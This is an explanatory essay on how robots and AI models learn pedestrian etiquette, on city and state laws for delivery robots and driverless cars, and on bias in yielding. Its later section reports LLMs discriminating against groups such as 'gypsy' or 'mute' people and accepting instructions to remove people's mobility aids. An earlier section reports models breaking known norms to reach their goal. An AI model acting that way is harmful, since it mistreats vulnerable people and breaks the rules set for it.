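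Describing the facts helped almost as much as stating the rule. The description of the queue mentioned only that several people were standing in an ordered line near the pickup point. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is picking out which parts of a scene matter. However, some descriptions also reminded the agent of the norm. The one for private rooms included the instruction to "consider whether you should enter".

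This is compatible with Rezaei and colleagues' finding that few errors came from perception, because a model can identify every person in a line and still not treat the line as relevant to its errand. The description removes that difficulty because a person has already selected the facts that matter. An ordinary description doesn't single out those facts. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced the video with a detailed text summary, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 45.3% to 30.7%.

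Selecting the relevant facts automatically is harder. The small model that wrote hints for Gemini was trained on 1,100 artificial images with matching descriptions. It named the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes but in only 34% of those with a queue.

Failure to act on a known norm is the second-largest problem. Even when given the rule, the three models broke it in 36% of the trials. A language model sorted the failures by cause. As the hints became more explicit, failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3% to 12.5% of all trials, while cases where a model gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These labels are rough. One of the researchers checked 120 of them and agreed with 97.

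Telling the models the rule barely changed how often they used the crosswalk, so ignorance of the rule can't have been the main problem there. The controls may be part of the cause, because the agent can walk only to objects and people, not to an arbitrary spot on the ground.

### Rules that no model has read about

Much etiquette is local, and a robot may enter a building whose customs nobody has written down. In November 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (*NormGym*) tested whether newer models could learn such customs. They invented 50 arbitrary norms, including 16 about the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag or a staircase. The model spends 200 steps as a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café, where everyone else knows the norm. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X for one step. The model then has to run errands without breaking the norm.

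| | Errand completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |

The human figure overstates how well a typical person does, because it uses the best result from about four people for each of 25 norms. The 90.7% matters more because it shows that by late 2026 a strong model usually followed even a strange rule once it knew the rule, at least on a grid where software also reports everybody's position. The failures to act in *NormAct* may therefore have become less common since, but this test can't show how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from a simpler world.

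The models still had trouble learning the rule. They corrected their idea of the norm mostly after breaking it themselves, less after seeing others punished, and hardly at all after watching people comply. GPT-5.6 Sol at one point assumed that it had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw others come closer 173 times without punishment, but dropped the assumption only after it received a red X itself. Most human participants said they had learned mainly by watching others, or equally from watching and from their own mistakes.

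A robot that learns this way has to offend people before it can improve, and people often don't complain, as Milgram found in queues. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### Connecting a model to a moving robot

A language or vision model can output the robot's motion directly, adjust the planner's cost function, or choose among paths that a planner proposes. Direct output is the riskiest option. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model asked to draw a path mostly drew a straight line to the goal, regardless of what was in the way.

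*VLM-Social-Nav* (2024) is an early example of adjusting the cost function. Its vision-language model recommends a movement in words, and the planner penalises each possible movement according to how much it differs from the recommendation.

Fang and colleagues had the model choose a path instead. Their four-legged robot works as follows:

1. A camera and a laser scanner locate the people nearby, and a neural network predicts where they will walk over the next 2.4 seconds.
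2. A conventional planner finds many collision-free routes to the goal, including detours, and keeps three to six that differ clearly.
3. Software draws these routes on the camera image and numbers them.
4. The vision-language model describes each route in a sentence, picks the one that best respects social conventions and gives a reason.
5. The scene has changed by then, so the robot takes whichever of its current routes is closest to the chosen one, while a faster controller keeps it from hitting anyone.

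GPT-4o was too slow for the fourth step, so the researchers had it choose routes in 4,851 images and trained a smaller model to copy its choices. The robot's etiquette was therefore learned from GPT-4o. In a separate study with 54 people, one of the model's top two routes matched the route people chose most often in most scenes.

The researchers staged four scenes: a worker on a ladder, two people walking and talking, a photographer with a model, and a queue at a vending machine. In three trials of each, the robot never entered the space it was supposed to avoid. With a different planner, which forecasts how groups move, the robot spent an average of 20 seconds inside the queue. The results are encouraging, but twelve trials are few, since a robot that intruded one time in five would still have a 7% chance of completing all twelve without intruding.

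The conventional planning software also helps, because predicting where people are heading leaves the model fewer rude routes to reject. In a test on ten recorded scenes, 39% of the proposed routes cut through a group when the planner ignored where people were heading, but only 9% did when it predicted their movement 2.4 seconds ahead. The robot can still overlook a long queue, because the model receives only the current image and the line may extend beyond it.

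### Four seconds late

Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *G2-Nav*, measured how long the model takes and tested their robot in real crowds. Their model doesn't choose a path. It receives three images taken a second apart and a list of detected objects, and gives each object a score. Objects to avoid get 1 to 5, irrelevant ones get 0, and a person worth following gets −1. The planner then minimises

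cost = distance to goal + obstacles + Σ (score × bump around the object) + ground to avoid,

with weights on the first three terms. A high score makes a tall bump that the robot steers around, and a negative score makes a dip that attracts it.

The online model took 4 seconds on average to answer. In that time, a robot moving at its top speed of 1 metre per second and a person walking towards it at 1.3 metres per second get 9.2 metres closer. By Goffman's estimate, strangers start checking each other only about two seconds before they meet, so the encounter can be over before the answer arrives.

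The robot therefore doesn't wait for the model. New objects get a score of 3 until the model has rated them, and a separate check brakes the robot if anything unexpected is in the path it will take over the next 1.5 seconds. Other designs pair a slow model with a fast planner. *Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation* (2026) describes robots that update their reading of the terrain 1.2 times a second and their path 7.3 times a second.

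Liao and colleagues compared several systems in a crowded campus corridor 150 metres long, with six runs each:

| System | Average time | Time within 0.3 m of an obstacle | Interventions in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the model | 278 s | 6.9 s | 0 |
| Social force model | 352 s | 4.4 s | 16 |
| Path choice by the model | 518 s | 10.2 s | 21 |

The third row shows Fang and colleagues' method, but with the same general-purpose online model instead of the one they trained. This change probably made the method look worse. The delay hurt it more because it follows a path that the model chose seconds earlier.

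In recordings of human-steered robots, Liao and colleagues found that 82% of the benefit of the model's scores remained after a 4-second delay. By their figures, the planned path would then be about 0.65 metres from the human operator's on average, compared with 0.55 metres at the shorter delay they used for the recordings. A network called CityWalker, which learned from videos and doesn't use a language model, averaged 0.60 metres. Many other tests don't measure the effect of this delay. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks freeze the scene while the model computes.

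The corridor trial is good evidence of safe driving but weak evidence of etiquette. Nobody asked the pedestrians what they thought, and the model's instructions called for "safe and efficient forward navigation" without mentioning manners. *NormAct* showed that models often neglect norms that nobody mentions. The cost function also has no term for a group. It assigns a separate area of high cost to each person in a queue, so the lowest-cost path can still run between two of them.

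Engineers could fix both problems by asking the model directly whether the people ahead are queuing, and for what. A conventional planner could then put a barrier around the line, as Eirale and colleagues' planner does, or increase a setting such as SoGuDiff's respect for groups. A queue or a funeral procession lasts for minutes, so an answer that is four seconds old is still useful, but at a doorway the robot has to rely on faster software.

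## What do cities and governments require of machines in public space?

Laws on sidewalk robots mostly limit speed and size, require some form of human supervision, and include a brief requirement to yield to pedestrians. Neither San Francisco's ordinance nor Pennsylvania's statute mentions queues or people walking together. To prove that a robot broke the law by driving slowly through the line at a food truck, someone would have to show that it failed to yield. Driverless cars are subject to far more laws because traffic rules already apply to them, but legislators wrote those rules for a driver who can receive a ticket.

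### Pedestrian, vehicle or a class of its own

Traffic law generally keeps motor vehicles off sidewalks, so a legislature that wants delivery robots there has to class them as something else. Pennsylvania classed them as pedestrians in its General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020), which became Act 106. The bill lists three kinds of pedestrian: a person on foot, a disabled person in a wheelchair or similar device, and a "personal delivery device". These robots need no registration, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021). They have the same rights as other pedestrians, according to *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* from the state's transport department, PennDOT, so a driver who has to stop for a person at a crosswalk presumably has to stop for a robot too.

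San Francisco created a separate class for sidewalk delivery robots. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* sets out the rules, which took effect in January 2018 and allow robots only for testing. Each company may run up to three robots, with a limit of nine across the city. Japan also has a separate class, the "remotely operated small vehicle", which has mostly followed pedestrian rules since an amendment to the Road Traffic Act took effect in April 2023.

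| | San Francisco | Pennsylvania | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Own class, testing only | Pedestrian | Own class, mostly pedestrian rules |
| Top speed on sidewalks | 3 mph (4.8 km/h) | 12 mph (19 km/h) | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) |
| Weight limit | None | 550 lb (249 kg) without cargo | None |
| Must yield to | Pedestrians and cyclists | Pedestrians and cyclists | Pedestrians |
| Width | Sidewalk at least 6 ft (1.8 m), or room for disabled people to pass | Robot at most 32 in (81 cm) | Robot at most 70 cm |
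| Human operator | Within 30 ft (9 m) | Within 30 ft at first, later remote | Remote |
| Reporting | Data, incidents and complaints every month | Accidents within 24 hours if the state requires it, and a yearly list | Notice to the prefecture before starting |

San Francisco's width rule applies to the sidewalk, while Pennsylvania's applies to the robot. The widest robot Pennsylvania allows would leave 40 inches clear on a six-foot sidewalk, slightly more than the 36 inches that American accessibility standards require for a route. On a five-foot sidewalk it would leave 28 inches, too little for many wheelchairs.

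Pennsylvania's other limits are generous too. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* gives Washington State's weight limit as 120 pounds. A 550-pound robot at 12 miles per hour has about 64 times the kinetic energy of one of Starship's 35-kilogram robots at 4 miles per hour. Most robots in use are well below these limits, but a company could introduce a much heavier and faster model without a change in the law.

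In December 2021, Toronto's city council banned delivery robots from sidewalks and cycle lanes after its accessibility committee raised concerns about the robots' effect on disabled people. PennDOT later listed Tiny Mile, a Toronto company whose robots had been operating in the city, as authorised to run robots in Philadelphia from March 2025.

### What "yield" leaves open

The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for many American traffic laws, defines right of way as the right to go ahead of someone else when the two would be in danger of colliding unless one gave way. Under this definition, a pedestrian who steps aside early removes the danger before the robot has to do anything, so this accommodation work leaves fewer violations to punish. The leaflet distributor in Seoul who had learned to go around the robots would probably have had no case against them.

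The word "yield" also doesn't specify how early the robot must act. Goffman's pedestrians start checking each other at up to about 6 metres. A robot at San Francisco's limit of 3 miles per hour and a person walking towards it close that distance in 2.3 seconds, or in 0.9 seconds if the robot is moving at Pennsylvania's limit. A robot can brake in time to avoid a collision but too late for the person to see that it is giving way.

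A duty to yield also does not require the robot to show that it is yielding, so the robot can obey the law and still cause the halting problem.

The duty to yield is hardest to apply when the robot can't give way to everyone. Suppose it is at the bottom of a sidewalk ramp. A wheelchair user in the road wants to come up, and someone with a stroller behind the robot wants to go down. If the robot backs up, it makes way for the wheelchair user but blocks the stroller. The wheelchair user should probably go first, because waiting in the road is dangerous, but the duty applies equally to both.

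Two robots can have a similar problem. Pennsylvania's robots must yield to all pedestrians and are themselves pedestrians, so the law, read literally, requires each robot to yield to the other. Courts would surely resolve this, but robots do get stuck this way. *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (My Magic 94.9, 2026, reprinted from the news site Next City) describes two delivery robots in Miami that blocked each other until one backed out.

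Legislators could write a more exact duty, such as never making a person change speed or direction, but a robot that followed it would hardly move in a crowd. In the close encounters on the Arizona campus, two thirds of the pedestrians changed speed or direction, as people also do for each other.

An earlier draft of the Pennsylvania bill contained a more flexible duty to avoid "unreasonably interfering with" pedestrians, but the legislature replaced that section. The duty would have covered a robot parked on a ramp even if no one was about to collide with it, although someone would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable.

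### Chicago's pilot

Chicago permits robots temporarily while it studies them, under a pilot the City Council approved in 2022. Under the terms the City of Chicago (2022) announced, the consumer protection department licenses the companies and runs the pilot with the transport department. Permits normally last two years. In 2025, McDevitt reported in The Daily Line on a proposal to extend the permit of Coco, then the only operator, to give the city and the company more time to test the business.

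By early 2026, Coco and Serve Robotics had about 100 delivery robots in Chicago, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). Alderman Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward on the City Council, surveyed residents about letting the robots into more of the ward. 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026) reports that 83.7% of respondents from the ward strongly disagreed with an expansion. La Spata refused to let either company expand there but let Coco keep its existing area. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the share of all residents who strongly disagree may be lower.

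Opponents also started a petition, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*, which had more than 3,600 signatures by mid-February. They want the city to pause the pilot until it publishes its findings on safety and disability access, holds a public hearing and sets clear rules. In September, Coco apologised after a cluster of its robots blocked a sidewalk.

The pilot has kept growing elsewhere in Chicago. In December 2026, Serve expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*. The City Council must act before May 2027 for the pilot to continue, according to Particle.news' *Chicago Petition Seeks Pause on Sidewalk Delivery Robots as City Reviews Safety*.

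### When cities have little say

In Florida, state law gives delivery robots the same rights as pedestrians and prevents cities from banning them or limiting their number, according to the Miami Herald. Cities can still regulate some details. In Coral Gables, one commissioner proposed a limit of 6 miles per hour and another wanted 7 or 8 to make deliveries more efficient, Coral Gables Magazine reports. Traveling at 8 miles per hour instead of 6 saves two and a half minutes on a one-mile delivery but, with the same braking, makes the stopping distance 78% longer.

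Miami Beach debated whether to require robots to make a warning noise, as San Francisco does. In Miami Today's *Miami Beach rolling out protocols for delivery robots*, one participant worries that residents will complain about constant beeping, and that changing the rule would take months of public hearings. Blind pedestrians benefit most from the noise, but it also bothers people, especially those who live beside a busy route. A city can't easily choose the right volume in advance, so it would do better to require a noise by ordinance and let officials adjust the sound.

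Miami-Dade County tried to regulate delivery robots countywide. A memorandum by the county attorney put the proposal on the July agenda (Bonzon-Keenan, 2026, *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*). It included speed limits, permits, fines of up to $500, live monitoring and incident reports within 24 hours (Bahamonde, 2026, *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad*). But commissioners then learned that running the scheme would cost more than its fees would raise, which the county code forbids (Miami Today, 2026, *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations*).

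A Pennsylvania city can ban robots from a particular street or sidewalk if it has consulted the company and finds the robots hazardous there. Otherwise the state regulates them, and an application counts as approved if the state hasn't decided within 30 days. In San Francisco, a company must post notices along its route for 20 days, and the public works director must hold a hearing.

Britain has no specific law on delivery robots, though they already run in seven towns and cities, according to the pedestrian charity Living Streets. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) quotes a minister as saying that the robots operate in partnership with local authorities. A bill before Parliament would allow formal trials "with a view to creating a clear, lawful route to market", which suggests that the present route is not entirely clear. Local leaders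 would decide whether to hold a trial, and the government has promised a public consultation before any permanent rules.

### The case for robots and the case against

Robot companies argue that a small electric machine is a more sensible way to deliver a burrito than a car, and they promise cheaper delivery. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center (NJDOT BPRC) cites a study in which robots, in the best cases, cut operating costs by 57% and energy use by 42%. The benefit to traffic depends on what the robot replaces. Replacing a car makes the street quieter, while replacing a bicycle courier moves a delivery from the road to the sidewalk.

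Supporters also hope that robots will help people who can't easily go out, but the evidence for this is still thin. In the four-city trial that included the Kiwibots in Pittsburgh, the researchers concluded that robots were "not ready to fulfill essential community needs". Streetsblog SF's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* quotes one of them, Nico Larco, on failed deliveries of medicine. A wealthy customer can drive to the pharmacy, but an older person who relies on the robot may have no alternative.

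The trial found no significant conflicts with pedestrians. But each city had fewer than ten robots, and Larco expects that larger fleets or denser districts could bring different problems.

Living Streets wants a complete ban. It argues that robots obstruct everyone, especially disabled people, blind people and families with small children. It cites a YouGov poll in which 60% of respondents said robots should not be on pavements, but does not give the sample size. Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of Deliveroo, replies that such concerns are easy to raise in theory and that robots blend in once they are on the streets. This may well be true for people who can step around the robots, but it may not be for those who can't.

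Opponents also object in principle to the commercial use of sidewalks. "Our pavements are not for sale," a Living Streets spokesperson said. Couriers use sidewalks for business too, but a company can add robots much faster than a city can widen a sidewalk. Advertising strengthens the objection, because a robot covered in advertisements earns money just by being in public. The 2025 proposal in Chicago would have allowed such advertising, while Coral Gables voted to limit it.

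### How to cite a car that has no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write an ordinary ticket, because there was no driver to name on it. A state law passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, partly fixed this problem. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to its manufacturer, which must forward it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours.

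The notice carries no fine, but it gives evidence to the DMV, which controls the company's operating permit. This approach suits software because a ticket corrects one human driver, while a fault in a fleet can cause the same violation in many cars. Waymo's 12 known citations for passing school buses came from one prediction error, which fining each car separately would not have fixed.

The DMV can also restrict part of a service, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 but let it continue on city streets. Under the same 2024 law, emergency officials can order a fleet to avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to do so. Such an order would help keep cars away from a fire, but it would help less with cars that have already stalled, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

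The notices cover poor etiquette only when it breaks a traffic law. California forbids drivers to stop in a way that blocks the normal movement of traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safety. When a car hesitates for 11 seconds in front of a family, the company can argue that the car stopped because it couldn't reliably predict what they would do. A traffic rule alone doesn't establish whether a competent car would have been able to.

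### "Careful and competent"

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act's whole regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act holds cars to a higher standard than the behavior of the average driver. A car that ignored pedestrians at crosswalks as often as drivers around St. Paul did would pass a test based on what drivers usually do, which is a descriptive norm. It would fail the Act's test because a careful and competent driver stops, and the Act measures cars against what drivers ought to do, which is an injunctive norm.

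The phrase comes from criminal law. British courts have long decided whether somebody drove carelessly by asking what a competent and careful driver would have done. It is also an offence in Britain to inconvenience others by driving without reasonable consideration for them. Under the Act, a self-driving vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence for a human driver. Inconsiderate driving should count, so the regulator could act on at least some rudeness even when nobody gets hurt.

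A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right or suspend its authorisation. A person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself.

The standard gives engineers little guidance in advance. They cannot work out from "careful and competent" whether a car should set off when the chance that a pedestrian is waving it on is 95% or 99%. They will find out from test scenarios and from the regulator's decisions, which may take years to accumulate. The word "safe" may also dominate in practice, because injuries are much easier to count than confused pedestrians.

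### Limits, standards and permits

Fixed limits are the easiest rules to enforce. A log shows whether a robot exceeded 3 miles per hour, and the company knows the limit before it builds the machine. But a robot can obey every limit and still be a nuisance, and a strict limit can forbid harmless behaviour, such as driving at 5 miles per hour along an empty sidewalk at night.

An open standard such as "careful and competent" or "unreasonably interfering" can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but it stays vague unless people bring cases and courts decide them. Few pedestrians will go to court because a robot delayed them by three seconds. Open standards therefore suit driverless cars better than sidewalk robots, since one mistake by a car can kill someone and a regulator watches the cars closely.

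Permits avoid both difficulties if the city can act on a pattern of small offences. San Francisco can immediately revoke a company's permit for breaking the permit's conditions, and the company can never get another. Pennsylvania can revoke one only after a wilful violation that caused death, serious injury or property damage, or if the company has shown that it can't operate safely, so a robot's rudeness alone would hardly ever be enough.

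San Francisco's penalty, by contrast, is so severe that officials may hesitate to use it for anything minor. Smaller sanctions, such as freezing the fleet at its current size or keeping robots off one street at lunchtime, are more credible. La Spata's refusal to let the robots spread and the DMV's freeway ban were both restrictions of this kind, although neither was a response to bad manners alone.

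Complaints can help reveal a pattern, and Chicago planned to consider complaints to its 311 service line when it assessed the pilot, according to Smart Cities Dive. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge says people only occasionally report being "treated brusquely" by a robot. This is only mildly reassuring, because people often stay silent even when somebody cuts in front of them, as in Milgram's queues, and complaining to a city takes more effort than objecting to a queue-jumper.

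Complaint counts also need to be compared with the size of each company's operation. If one company has 10 robots and 5 complaints and another has 100 robots and 20 complaints, the second has more complaints in total but fewer per robot. Under the text of Pennsylvania's bill, the public can request each company's list of accidents but not its number of trips, so an outsider can't work out how often its robots have accidents.

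### Fees and data

The cost of permits and inspections per robot depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Suppose a city needs one inspector at $100,000 a year and charges robot operators a fee to cover it. With 100 robots, the fee would be $1,000 per robot, or 33 cents per delivery if each robot makes 3,000 deliveries a year. With nine robots, San Francisco's maximum, the fee would be over $11,000 per robot. This makes it hard for a county like Miami-Dade, which may not spend more on a scheme than it earns from it, to regulate robots while there are still few of them, which is when rules are easiest to change.

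Some cities hope to earn more than the cost of supervision. My Magic 94.9 reports that Washington, D.C. and West Hollywood are working with robot companies on new sources of revenue and on tracking sidewalk problems. A robot that passes the same broken ramp every day can report it, and the city could use the fees for repairs. Hoboken, New Jersey, hired robots in summer 2026 just to survey sidewalks and ramps. Repairs would give disabled residents something in return for sharing the sidewalk. But a city that depends on income from robots has a reason to overlook complaints about them.

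To judge whether robots are polite, a city needs to know how many trips they made, how often they stopped close to people, how long they blocked ramps and what people complained about. Data about cracked pavement won't show this. San Francisco requires monthly reports of some of this information, including public complaints, as well as collisions and malfunctions. New Jersey has no uniform rules. In October 2025, an Avride robot hit a cyclist in Jersey City, leaving the rider with a concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot then appeared to drive off until a bystander stopped it. The first rule to write may be that robots, like drivers, must stay at the scene after a crash.

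More reporting can conflict with privacy. San Francisco's ordinance also covers photographic data, and a robot's cameras film everyone it passes. In October 2026, two class actions in Chicago accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. Hoboken doesn't let its survey robots store personal information. A city can apply the same rule to delivery robots and still learn most of what it needs, because counting blocked ramps doesn't require storing personal information.

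## Whose customs should a machine learn?

The law leaves most of a robot's etiquette to its maker, and the simplest choice is to have it copy how people in the area already behave. But people are more polite to some than to others, so a robot that copied them faithfully could treat some people worse even if no engineer intended it.

### Whom drivers stop for

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in Portland, Oregon, reported in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014). Three Black and three white men in their twenties, of similar build and identically dressed, stepped up to the kerb at a marked crosswalk without lights. Oregon drivers must stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law. In 88 crossings, about twice as many cars drove past the Black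 men, who waited 32% longer.

Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, ran a larger version at another Portland crossing, this time with women too. The crosswalk was unmarked at first, and the first car stopped in only 9 of 319 trials, so a racial difference could hardly have shown up. The city then painted stripes and a stop line and put up signs. After that, the first car stopped for 59% of the white pedestrians and 49% of the Black pedestrians. The results for men at the two marked crosswalks can be compared directly:

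| | 2014, white men | 2014, Black men | 2017, white men | 2017, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car stopped | 56% | 49% | 56% | 46% |
| Cars that drove past | 0.98 | 2.02 | 1.50 | 2.05 |
| Seconds waited | 7.4 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Car stopped behind the line | not measured | not measured | 52% | 29% |

The large differences found in 2014 did not replicate. In the later experiment, neither the number of cars that drove past nor the waiting time differed significantly by race. The share of first cars that stopped differed significantly only when the women were included. Still, the differences in every row are in the same direction, and the one at the stop line is large. Drivers in Portland probably treat Black men somewhat worse, but each group had only three men, so some of the difference may come from how particular men stood or looked at the cars.

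*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) compared one Black and one white woman at two crosswalks in Las Vegas. At the crosswalk in a high-income area, drivers yielded slightly more often to the Black woman while she waited at the kerb (55% against 47%). But once she was in the road, cars drove through in 20.6% of her crossings, compared with 2.9% of the white woman's, according to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. There was no significant difference at the crosswalk in the low-income area.

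Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, in *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, avoided the problem of small casts by analysing more than 1,000 hours of video from two junctions in Austin, Texas. In 3,124 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, drivers failed to yield more often to people who were older, Black or Brown, or male. Nobody controlled how these pedestrians behaved, and crossing illegally was the strongest predictor of a driver not yielding. The researchers accounted for illegal crossing, but the pedestrians may have differed in other ways that were not visible on video.

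### Who steps aside on the sidewalk

The evidence on gender is weaker and partly contradictory. In *I decided to start walking down the street like a man*, the writer Rachel Hewitt (2019) describes a month of refusing to step aside in London. She collided with two or three men a day, but with only one woman all month. She also cites experiments from the 1970s in which pedestrians gave men more room than women.

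*Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions* (Stulp, Buunk and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar test with 15 walkers in a Dutch shopping street. The walkers went against the flow and avoided eye contact, while an observer noted who stepped aside. Men and women stepped aside about equally often, which doesn't fit Hewitt's experience. Passers-by gave way more often to tall walkers, and more often to women than to men of the same height (76% against 65% at 180 centimetres). Young women in the region are on average about 13 centimetres shorter than young men, so the effects of height and sex partly cancel out.

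Even the effect of height may depend on the setting. The Psychologist describes a laboratory study in which about a quarter of the participants usually gave way and another quarter usually went first. These tendencies were unrelated to height, weight, age, gender or personality.

*Invisible walls* (Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) reports four field experiments with 4,911 pedestrians on a Californian campus. In one, two actors faced each other across a path, and the odds that a pedestrian walked between them were about twice as high when both actors were women as when both were men. In another, a single actor stood in front of a sign or mural, and the actor's gender made no difference. The pedestrian's gender had no effect in any of the four experiments.

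Terwilliger and colleagues suggest that such results are so inconsistent because opposite behaviors cancel out in the average. One man may push past a woman because he expects her to move, while another keeps his distance out of gallantry. A wide berth can also mean either respect or aversion. Software that learns only distances would copy these behaviors without distinguishing the motives behind them.

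### Nonperson treatment

Goffman used the term *nonperson treatment* for acting as if someone present were not there. It differs from civil inattention, which still acknowledges the stranger with a glance. His examples from mid-century America include servants, children, Black people and mental patients. People may talk about a patient in the patient's presence, or carry on a private conversation while a waitress clears the table.

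Not glancing at people is insulting when the same kinds of people can never count on being noticed, but it isn't always an insult. Stenographers and camera operators often need others to ignore them, and half of the passers-by in the Helsinki study never looked at the woman they passed.

A route planner that represents everybody as a moving obstacle ignores everyone equally, but a camera system can overlook some people more than others. The robot then can't yield to the people it misses, even if its planner is designed to give way. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which person detectors, including some used in social robots, were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin.

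### How a machine could learn to discriminate

Suppose a driverless car learns from recordings of the marked crosswalk in the 2017 experiment, and its network can detect a pedestrian's race from the images. Under the formula for inferring scores from behaviour, stopping for a white pedestrian scores ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36 points better than driving on, while stopping for a Black pedestrian scores ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04 points worse. A car that always took the higher-scoring option would stop for every white pedestrian at the kerb and no Black pedestrian, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

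Real cars have separate rules about safety and right of way, which should prevent anything so stark. The danger is greater in behavior those rules don't specify, such as how close to a person the car stops.

Removing race from the input solves the problem in this example. The first car stopped in 55% of all trials, so a driverless car would learn to stop for everyone. But bias can also enter indirectly. In Goddard and colleagues' data, once the first car had driven past a Black man, at least one more car also drove past in about 88% of cases, compared with 50% for white men. They suggest that drivers may copy the car ahead. A driverless car that copied the car ahead would inherit the bias without any information about the pedestrian.

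Accurate predictions can also be unfair. If shorter people do give way more often, a delivery robot could save time by steering towards them.

Language models also bring in associations from text. Azeem and colleagues tested several of them on robot tasks such as keeping a distance, choosing a facial expression, rescuing people and helping in the home. They used an established method in which the model estimates how well each of a robot's possible actions suits the task, and varied the prompt's description of the person. Models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "european" or "able-bodied". Every model failed the tests, and some accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids.

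These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The prompts also named each person's identity, whereas a sidewalk robot would have to infer it from an image. That difference may matter little in practice, because some planners have a vision-language model describe the scene in words before choosing a route.

A robot needs to know that someone has a cane to let that person go first, so engineers can't delete every personal characteristic from such a description. But they can change only the person's race in an otherwise identical scene and check whether the robot's choice changes. A city could also repeat the Portland experiment with robotaxis. Reliably detecting a gap as large as the one between 59% and 49% would take about 390 crossings per group, far more than the 88 in the original experiment.

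### Custom, deference or a separate code

One answer is that a machine should follow local custom as a courteous person would. People can then predict what the machine will do without learning anything new. This is clearly right for conventions such as which side to pass on, where a robot with its own rule would get in people's way. Following local custom also allows for exceptions that nobody has written down.

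This answer depends mostly on the word "courteous". A courteous person in Portland stops for everyone, but the average driver there did not. Recordings don't show which customs are worth copying and which are prejudices, so someone has to decide. A robot's position also differs from a person's. People were more willing to make way at a lift for a human courier than for a robot carrying the same meal, so a robot that copies the courier may claim a courtesy that people don't want to extend to it.

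Others would have the machine *always defer*. A robot doesn't get tired and has no appointments or errands of its own, so it may as well wait. Deference is easy to explain, and a robot that gives way to everybody it detects can't favour one group over another. Deference would also end the robot privilege that researchers described in Seoul.

When a delivery robot gives way to pedestrians, it delays a customer, perhaps someone who ordered because walking to the shop is difficult. If the robot lets 30 people go ahead and saves each of them two seconds, the meal arrives a minute later. The pedestrians together gain the same minute that the customer loses, so comparing total time doesn't settle who should wait. The pedestrians have a stronger claim because they didn't choose the service, whereas the customer did and can find out about the delay in advance. That justifies the robot giving way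 more readily than a human courier would, but not waiting without limit. A robot that never takes its turn may also block a ramp, and people who know that it always yields may exploit it.

A third possibility is to give machines a *stated code* that anyone can read. It might require a robot to keep to the local side, join queues at the back, leave ramps free, and never ask a person to move if it can go around. Inspectors could check whether robots follow these rules, and pedestrians could learn what to expect. A code also leaves less room for bias. Kahn and colleagues recommend making yielding feel less optional to drivers, since people discriminate more easily when they are free to decide.

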